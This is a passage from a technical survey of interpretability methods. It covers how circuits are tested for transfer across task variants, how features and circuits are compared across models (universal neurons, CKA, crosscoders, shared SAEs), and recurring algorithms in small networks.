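A model may do badly at a task because of the dataset. GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B split many numbers into several tokens, so the "right answer" to an addition may be only part of a number. Rai and colleagues therefore studied addition only in Llama 3.1 8B, which got at least 97% of the sums right. They applied their accuracy requirement to whole tasks, and some of the variants they kept were much harder. On one of these variants, Qwen's logit difference was almost the same with the whole circuit ablated as in the intact model. The normalised faithfulness score divides by the gap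 between these two values, so it became too unstable to use, and the team dropped the comparison. This gap is worth checking as well as accuracy.

The prompts used to find a circuit should not also be used to test it. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing. Makou and colleagues divided 1,500 sequences into 1,050 for discovery, 225 for choosing how heavily to prune and 225 for the final test. Separate test prompts help detect a circuit that fits only the prompts used to find it. But they come from the same template as the discovery prompts, so checking whether the circuit works beyond that template requires a *transfer test*, which measures the circuit on a different kind of prompt.

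### One circuit from two tasks

A circuit that performs well on its whole dataset may still combine several mechanisms. To demonstrate this, Rai and colleagues found circuits for addition and for boxes in Llama 3.1 8B, then searched again on an even mixture of the two tasks. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges. The table gives their faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit:

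| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other task, but the mixed circuit does both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. It is mostly the two circuits combined, though its faithfulness scores would not show this. The prompts need not be split evenly between tasks. For names and sequences in GPT-2, the mixed circuit did nearly as well on names as a dedicated circuit when only 30% of the prompts involved names.

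This does not always happen. When the team used EAP instead of EAP-IG on the same mixture of addition and boxes, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

Nobody would mix addition and boxes by accident, but a single task can also involve more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks by changing one thing at a time, such as the number of people, the phrasing or which box the question asks about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. If $f(C_i,D_j)$ is the faithfulness on variant $j$ of the circuit found on variant $i$, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

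$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

Some loss can arise by chance because the test set is small. To estimate how much, the team repeatedly drew two random resamples of each test set and recorded the difference between the same circuit's scores on them. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss exceeded 95% of these differences for the noisier of the two variants. The cutoff for a typical variant was 0.056.

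| Task | Both directions worked | One worked | Neither worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. But about three quarters of the pairs come from the boxes task, so the total reflects that task more than circuits in general. The rate would have been much higher with more variants of the sequence task.

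A failure in only one direction is ambiguous, because one variant may require everything the other does and more, as when a circuit for adding three numbers also works for two but a circuit for adding two fails on three. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

### Grouping the prompts first

Their remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits:

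1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, instead of averaging over the dataset.
2. For each prompt, record which edges account for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar ones.
4. Find a circuit for each group, then test every circuit on held-out prompts from all the groups.

In GPT-2, this split a mixture of names and sequences into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, each resulting circuit clearly worked on a different variant.

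For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The team also gave the algorithm the number of variants within each task, which a researcher with a new dataset would not know. The groups are therefore best used as hypotheses, and the test in the last step is essential.

### Rare and common words

Makou and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. Because rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, they used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across bands. A fifth condition sampled words at their natural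 frequencies. They drew three sets of words for each condition and used ACDC to find a circuit for each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. The fraction of edges present in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. From this alone, one might conclude that larger models develop separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

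But on average, the circuits were only two or three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. The edges found in all five conditions were not enough for good performance, and in the largest model they kept only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. When the team swapped activations between prompts from different bands, the models' answers followed the swapped activation just as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band.

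Most of the variation in circuit structure was noise. In the largest model, when the team drew new words from the same band, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's data. A small change in the prompts can alter which of several interchangeable routes ACDC keeps.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms, chosen by a cue at the start of the prompt. With one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. With the other, it has to ignore the earlier text and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating MLP blocks damaged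 the memorised answers but not copying.

The team then applied their usual methods to those six models. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, but circuits for different rules did not. Edges outside the shared core that helped with one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas 81–97% of the benefit, by the same measure, had carried over between word frequencies. The methods can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct, but might miss subtler differences.

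### Why the two results are compatible

Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the rule, so the model could handle every prompt in the same way. Rai and colleagues changed things that can require a different computation, such as how many people are involved or where in a list the answer is. Their sequence task, which is also a form of copying, transferred both ways in all nine comparisons, so the two studies agree on the kind of task they share.

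They also agree that comparing edges is a poor way to tell whether two circuits work alike. In Rai and colleagues' study, median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one way and 0.45 for neither. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for different word frequencies overlapped even less, at 0.37, yet mostly transferred. The models and search methods differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but no single cutoff for overlap would separate the pairs that transfer from those that don't.

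Overlap gives every edge the same weight, so it can be low when two circuits differ in hundreds of interchangeable edges and high when they differ in one essential edge. A transfer test measures whether a circuit found on one dataset still performs the task on another, which is closer to what researchers want to know.

Transfer tests can mislead too. The mixed circuit for addition and boxes would pass a transfer test on both tasks because it contains both mechanisms. A circuit can also fail because the search removed too much of it. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues think this is because the circuits for rarer words were larger. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well, but those for rarer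 words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues avoided differences in circuit size by giving all their circuits the same number of edges.

### The same head with different inputs

A model can also use the same components in different ways on two prompts, and comparing only which components it uses would miss this. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt in the names task. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends to a particular token and looks for what caused it to attend there. It splits the output of each earlier component into pieces along the directions to which the head's attention is sensitive. It then removes these pieces, starting with the most influential, until the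 head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the *signals* that caused the attention, and the method traces each one back in the same way.

The team used 15 wordings and both orders of the two names. In GPT-2, the circuits formed two clear groups by name order, whatever the wording. In Pythia 160M, they grouped by wording instead. To represent each group, the team chose the circuit closest on average to all the others.

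Head 9.9, the name mover described earlier, appeared in both of GPT-2's groups but received very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second, and four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, that cue would point to the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals after reading passages of ordinary text in which each signal was strong, so they are only suggestive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that passed a basic statistical test.

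Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one group work on the other. Rai and colleagues tested transfer in GPT-2 and found that none of their seven pairs of variants of the names task transferred both ways, including the pair that compared the two name orders. This supports the view that name order affects how GPT-2 does the task. Makou and colleagues compared edges between whole components, so their study does not show whether the same components carry different signals for rare and common words.

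### Building a dataset

Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit a model uses to recall a country's capital. These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down the range of the claim, for example capitals of countries named in English sentences. Then list what else could produce the right answer. The capital is often also the largest city, so include countries such as Australia, Canada and Turkey, where it isn't. The same list is useful when training a probe.
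2. Write counterfactuals with the same number of tokens. Changing "France" to "Italy" finds components that carry the country, but not ones that recognise a question about capitals. For those, compare "The capital city of Australia is" with "The largest city in Australia is".
3. Make several variants that each change one thing, such as the phrasing, the language or how well known the countries are. Check the model's accuracy on each, and confirm that its logit difference is well above what remains when everything is ablated.
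4. Set aside some countries for testing, and at least one whole phrasing. Use a separate validation set to choose the size of the circuit.
5. If the study uses an SAE, check how much variance it explains on these prompts. If the figure is much lower than on general text, add latents trained on similar material.
6. Find a circuit for each variant, several times over with fresh samples of prompts. The differences between runs on the same variant show how much variation to expect from noise.
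7. Test every circuit on every variant, using circuits of equal size. If two fail in both directions, study them separately. If they transfer both ways, keep the edges that most runs select and test that smaller circuit again.
8. Look for mixtures within each variant by grouping prompts according to their edge scores, and test whether each group's circuit works on the others.
9. Check the main components on ordinary text that mentions countries and capitals, drawn from more than one source.

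## How do researchers test whether different models share features?

Researchers test whether two models share a feature by running both on the same text and looking for parts that respond to the same passages. If one model has a latent for French, for example, they look for a part of the other model that responds to the same French passages. Comparing the models' activations number by number wouldn't work, because the fifth number in one model's list doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other's, and the lists may differ in length.

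### Setting up the comparison

How similar two models' features are depends on whether the models differ only in their random seed or also in training data, size or architecture. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, so they treat the similarity between models that differ only in seed as a rough upper limit for models that differ more.

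The researcher also has to decide what counts as a match. Features that fire on the same text may still affect the output differently, as the two "green" features did.

Matches can also arise by chance. A researcher who compares one neuron with 100,000 others and keeps the highest correlation will probably find a fairly high one, because many neurons respond to common properties of text such as punctuation. The match is weak evidence of a shared feature until the researcher knows how high the best correlation would be if the neuron had no real counterpart.

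Models from different families also split text into different tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, deal with this by extending the stretch of text taken from each model until the two stretches match.

### Correlating neurons

Gurnee and colleagues studied five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different seeds. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, they computed its correlation with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens and kept the highest correlation with each of the other copies.

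For a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons, which is roughly a rotation of the layer's axes. The *excess correlation* of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of other copies, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and its best random mixtures average 0.30, the excess is 0.55.

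The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3%, passed. The share was similar for Pythia 160M and about 4% for GPT-2 small. A universal neuron usually had a good match in all four other copies, and many had a clear meaning, such as medical text or a comma in the previous token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that such neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints. It also found that ablating them significantly worsens the model's predictions.

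### Same features, different axes

Models may share more features than a figure of 1–5% suggests, because they can spread the same features over their neurons differently. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, vary independently and by the same amount. Model A has one neuron for each. Model B's two neurons compute $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. Each neuron in A then has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match in B. If B spread each feature evenly over 100 neurons, the correlation would fall to 0.1.

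Yet B holds the same information as A. Rotating B's activations by 45 degrees gives A's activations, and a linear probe could read $x_1$ equally well from either model. So the models' directions can be very similar even though the similarity between their neurons is low. The baseline also makes the test strict, because a shared feature scores low if random mixtures of neurons track it well too.

### Comparing whole activation spaces

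Other measures ignore rotations. The most common is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations on the same $n$ inputs, one row per input, with the average subtracted from each column. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, as in the example above.

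*Mutual nearest neighbours* compares two models only by which inputs have similar activations. For each input, the researcher lists the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in each model, then calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average of these shares over all inputs. If four of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that sentence scores 0.4.

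### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues used measures like these to argue for the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images. In one experiment, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better the language model, the more similar its activations were to those of the vision models.

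The most serious criticism is that bigger models get higher scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. The first is width, the number of values in each activation. For purely random activations of width $d$, CKA on $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(n+d)$, so two unrelated models of width 1,024 would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Real activations have more structure, but their chance scores also rise with width. For $k$ nearest neighbours, the chance score is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, or about 1% for ten neighbours on the same 1,024 inputs.

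The second cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, the reported score is the highest of 768.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each caption is paired with a random picture, and computing the score again. They do this many times and take the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

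$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with $\tau=0.5$ becomes 0.2. If the researcher reports the best pair of layers, they must also search all the layers for each shuffle and keep the best pair.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations matched those of vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the original. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had also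 reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

The contrast between the two measures is hard to interpret. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the measures differ both in scale (local or global) and in what they compare (neighbours or distances).

Captions also complicate the comparison because they describe a picture incompletely, and language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that correcting for this changes how models rank and how trends with model size are interpreted. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the original trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but language and vision models remain much less similar to each other than to other models of their own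 kind.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same things. A high score for the whole space also doesn't show which features the models share.

### Matching SAE latents

Researchers can find particular shared features by training an SAE on each model, running both models on the same text, and pairing each latent with the latent in the other SAE whose activations correlate best with its own. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is an early example.

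Several latents may have the same best match. If each can be used only once, the *Hungarian algorithm* finds the pairing with the highest total. Take these correlations:

| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Latent A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Choosing the best pair first matches A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6.

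This kind of matching usually pairs only a minority of latents. Most latents can also go unmatched between two SAEs trained on the same model, so the number of matches between those SAEs is a useful baseline for comparisons across models.

### Training one dictionary on several models

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For models A and B, with activations $h^A$ and $h^B$ on the same token,

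$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e^A h^A+W_e^B h^B+b_e),\qquad \hat h^A=W_d^A f+b^A,\qquad \hat h^B=W_d^B f+b^B$$

The models share the latent strengths $f$, but each latent $j$ has its own direction in each model, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h^A-\hat h^A\rVert^2+\lVert h^B-\hat h^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\big)$$

To see which model uses a latent, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

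$$R_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 or 0 suggests that only A or only B has it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Most latents were shared, and each version had between four and five thousand of its own. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in both versions, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was low or negative, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way.

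That comparison of directions makes sense only because fine-tuning starts from the original model's axes. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It found many "shared" latents whose directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero, and concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But if the two models' axes are unrelated, we would expect near-zero similarity even for features that really are shared.

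A crosscoder needs both models' activations to compute its latents. A *universal SAE* needs only one model's. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train it by repeating three steps:

1. Pick a model $i$ at random and encode its activations, keeping the $K$ strongest latents: $z=\text{TopK}\big(W_e^i(h^i-b^i)\big)$.
2. Reconstruct every model's activations from these latents, using a separate decoder for each model.
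3. Add up the errors, $\sum_j\lVert h^j-W_d^j z\rVert$, and update the encoder and decoder of model $i$.

Researchers trained a single sparse autoencoder with 6,144 latents on three vision models. More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three. A latent can fire equally often in each model but on different images, so the researchers also counted how often it fired in all three at once. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened 50–80% of the time. Some latents, including several that responded to lines converging in perspective, fired only for one model, DINOv2.

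### When a shared dictionary creates matches

Joint training rewards latents that help reconstruct every model's activations, so it can favour shared latents over equally good ones that fit a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match their universal latents to those of a separate SAE for each model. Only 23–38% of the universal latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The rest could be shared features that the separate SAEs did not learn, or combinations favoured by joint training.

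A more direct problem arises if a method selects the active latents for all the models together. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. In half of the training steps, the method scales the four models' latent strengths so that no model dominates, adds them up, and keeps the latents with the highest totals. Each latent is then on or off in all four models at once, so the method itself accounts for part of the correlation between its activations in different models.

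To avoid relying on this, Ognev and colleagues had one random model select the latents alone in the other half of the steps, and also tested each model selecting alone. In that test, all four models had an average of 59 of 128 latents in common for each token. The median correlation between models was 0.785, or 1.8 times that of the best matches between separately trained SAEs. SPARC, an older method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when the models selected latents together, but lower ones when each selected alone.

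Training still rewarded agreement, because each model's latents had to reconstruct the other models' activations. The labels are better evidence, since they played no part in training. Labels that clearly described a latent in one model usually described it well in the others, although only 17% of cases had a label clear enough to include. But scores for the latents' effects on the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models, so the models seem to share concepts more than ways of using them.

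*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) found similar agreement for a model that wasn't used to train the SAE. Small adapters first translate each model's activations into a common space, where a single SAE encodes them. Around 24 of the 32 strongest latents were the same for two models, an overlap of about 0.6. Pairs that included the new model overlapped as much as the others.

### When it hides or invents differences

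A crosscoder's loss favours shared latents, so the crosscoder can miss a feature that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found that even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average $R_j$ of 0.89, so they kept some connection to Qwen. Their solution, the *dedicated feature crosscoder*, reserves some latents for each model and fixes those latents' directions in the other model at zero. On artificial data with known features, it found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but usually also produced more false positives.

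On the real models, it found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. To check that each latent was exclusive to its model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each latent's direction into the other model, and steered both models. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. No single direction in Llama seems to correspond to Qwen's, though Llama may still have the concept of agreeing with the Party. The Llama latent appeared in two of three training runs, and most latents in the reserved groups didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, had also found that exclusive latents tend to fire often and on unrelated inputs.

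The opposite mistake is to label a shared feature as exclusive. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace this mistake to the penalty on the lengths of the directions. Suppose a latent should contribute 1.0 to a chat model's activation and 0.1 to its base model's. With $\lambda=0.4$, the loss is lowest when each contribution shrinks by $\lambda/2=0.2$, stopping at zero. The contributions become 0.8 and 0, so the latent appears exclusive to the chat model. The same thing can happen if other latents already reconstruct the feature in the base model.

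Their test, *latent scaling*, asks how much of the chat model's direction would help to reconstruct the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

They divide this by the equivalent figure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

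When Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed a version of this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their lengths, largely avoided the problem. The researchers then added this crosscoder's most chat-specific latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Early in a response, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%.

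### Same concepts, different layers

Two models can also represent the same concept at different depths, which a comparison of one layer from each would miss. Wilam's *What, Where, and How* (July 2026) compared two models trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, using 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports.

For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that all contained it but varied in other ways, and recorded which neurons were active on all of them. Wilam then removed the neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared without its usual role, for example "for" in a comment. The fraction of neurons left measures how much of the response is specific to the concept.

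The concepts ranked similarly in the two models by this measure, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the fraction peaked around layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek. If this holds more widely, researchers can reuse a list of concepts from one model but would need to find the right layer for each new model.

The similar rankings are limited evidence of shared features, because they show that the models devote relatively many neurons to the same concepts, not that the neurons do the same thing. Wilam also suggests that the fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is the same for both models and could make their rankings similar. The difference in depth may partly reflect the measurement, because Wilam used the same fixed threshold to count active neurons in both models, and their activations may differ in scale.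 Wilam tested the neurons by ablation only in Qwen on Python, where four concepts clearly passed and "break" failed.

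## How do researchers test whether the same circuits recur across models and tasks?

Two models can represent the same features and still compute with them in different ways. In Wilam's two code models, for example, the response to a concept built up differently from layer to layer. Researchers therefore have to compare circuits as well as features, and "the same circuit" can mean three things:

- *Same components*: the circuits use the same heads and MLP blocks. To test this, researchers compare lists of components or edges.
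- *Same roles*: the circuits contain the same kinds of component, such as induction heads and name movers, wherever these are in the model. Researchers have to test what each component does and whether the task depends on it.
- *Same algorithm*: the circuits get from input to answer by the same steps. Researchers have to change the information passed between steps and check that each model responds as the algorithm predicts.

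Comparing components by number makes sense only within one model, or between versions of it from different stages of training. The heads in a layer have no natural order. If a researcher swapped heads 3 and 7 in one layer, together with their weights, the model would still compute the same outputs. So there is no reason to expect a name mover head to be in the same place in two models trained from different random starts.

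### Same roles, different heads

Suppose models A and B differ only in their random seed, and both complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each has a logit difference of 4.0 and uses three main heads:

| Role | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that "John" is repeated | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Turn attention away from "John" | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Copy the remaining name | 9.9 | 10.4 |

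A researcher might get these results:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare head numbers | 3.0, 7.3, 9.9 | 5.2, 8.1, 10.4 | No |
| Copy score of the name mover | 96% | 97% | Yes |
| Ablate the name mover | 4.0 → 1.0 | 4.0 → 3.7 | No |
| Ablate the name mover and its backups | 4.0 → 0.8 | 4.0 → 0.9 | Yes |
| Make the middle head signal that "Mary" is repeated | 4.0 → −3.2 | 4.0 → −3.0 | Yes |

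The head numbers are uninformative. Ablating one head is misleading because model B has backup heads that take over. The last test is the best evidence for a shared algorithm because changing the information passed between two steps produces the predicted answer in both models.

The models could still differ in what that message contains. Suppose the researcher changes only the position that the middle head marks and keeps the name the same. If the logit difference falls to −1.0 in A but only to 3.1 in B, then A relies mainly on position and B on the name. The same three-step description of the algorithm fits both models, but a more detailed description would differ between them.

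### Heads that recur in language models

The earliest evidence was that attention heads with the same role appear in different models. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form in models of many sizes after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues described another recurring kind of head, which turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or one number into the next. They found that, across models of different sizes and architectures, these heads rely on similar features, including a set that represents numbers by their last digit.

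The same kind of attention head can affect a task differently in different models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the names task in Pythia models and found heads that lower the logits of names already mentioned. These heads resemble GPT-2 small's negative name movers, but in Pythia they help because they mostly lower the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

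Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks at checkpoints throughout training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In models of all sizes, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the model learned the task or just before.

Individual heads then gained and lost roles. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

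To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure three links in the names circuit. They scored each link by dividing the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have filled the same role. Name movers and the heads that make repeated names less likely accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer, and the other links generally scored above 50%. None of the scores shifted sharply when individual heads changed roles. The team looked only for roles already known from GPT-2, but the scores would have been low if other heads had produced most of the effect.

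The algorithm was also similar in larger models, with small differences. For instance, the circuit in Pythia 160M lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The models all came from one family and were trained on the same data. The tasks were also easy enough for small models, and harder tasks might allow a wider range of solutions.

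### What counts as the same algorithm?

Researchers can study algorithms more closely in tiny networks trained on arithmetic. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of a mathematical *group*. One such group is the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. The network receives two shuffles, $a$ and $b$, and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as both in succession.

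They proposed that the networks use *representations*, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

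A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any that distinguish the answers. Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups and two architectures with four seeds each, and trained 50 more networks on the shuffles of five objects. They concluded that every network used the same general algorithm, but that which representations it used, and how many, varied with the seed. They called this *weak universality*, as opposed to *strong universality*, in which similarly trained models would learn the same specific features and circuits.

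An explanation can pass several ablation tests and still be replaced by one that nobody had thought to test. The general algorithm had passed such tests in the network studied most closely. Ablating the directions for the main representation of the combined shuffle raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while ablating directions the algorithm doesn't use did no harm. But *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and reached a different explanation, in which the networks sort shuffles into sets called *cosets*, such as all the shuffles that move the first object to third place, and use these sets to narrow down the answer.

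Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face (10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock), led to a similar dispute. Earlier research had found a network that places each number on a circle and adds the two angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the *Clock* algorithm and found that other networks use the *Pizza* algorithm, which instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

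Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3, of 12 and 4, and of 6 and 10 all lie on the line from 2 to 8. The network can therefore work out the sum from the line. The logits for an answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of numbers around the circle. Pizza has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, the factor is zero, and every answer gets the same score. Networks get around this by combining several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

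Because of the extra factor, researchers can tell which algorithm a network uses from its outputs alone. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in that network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network had fixed, uniform attention, while a similar network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm.

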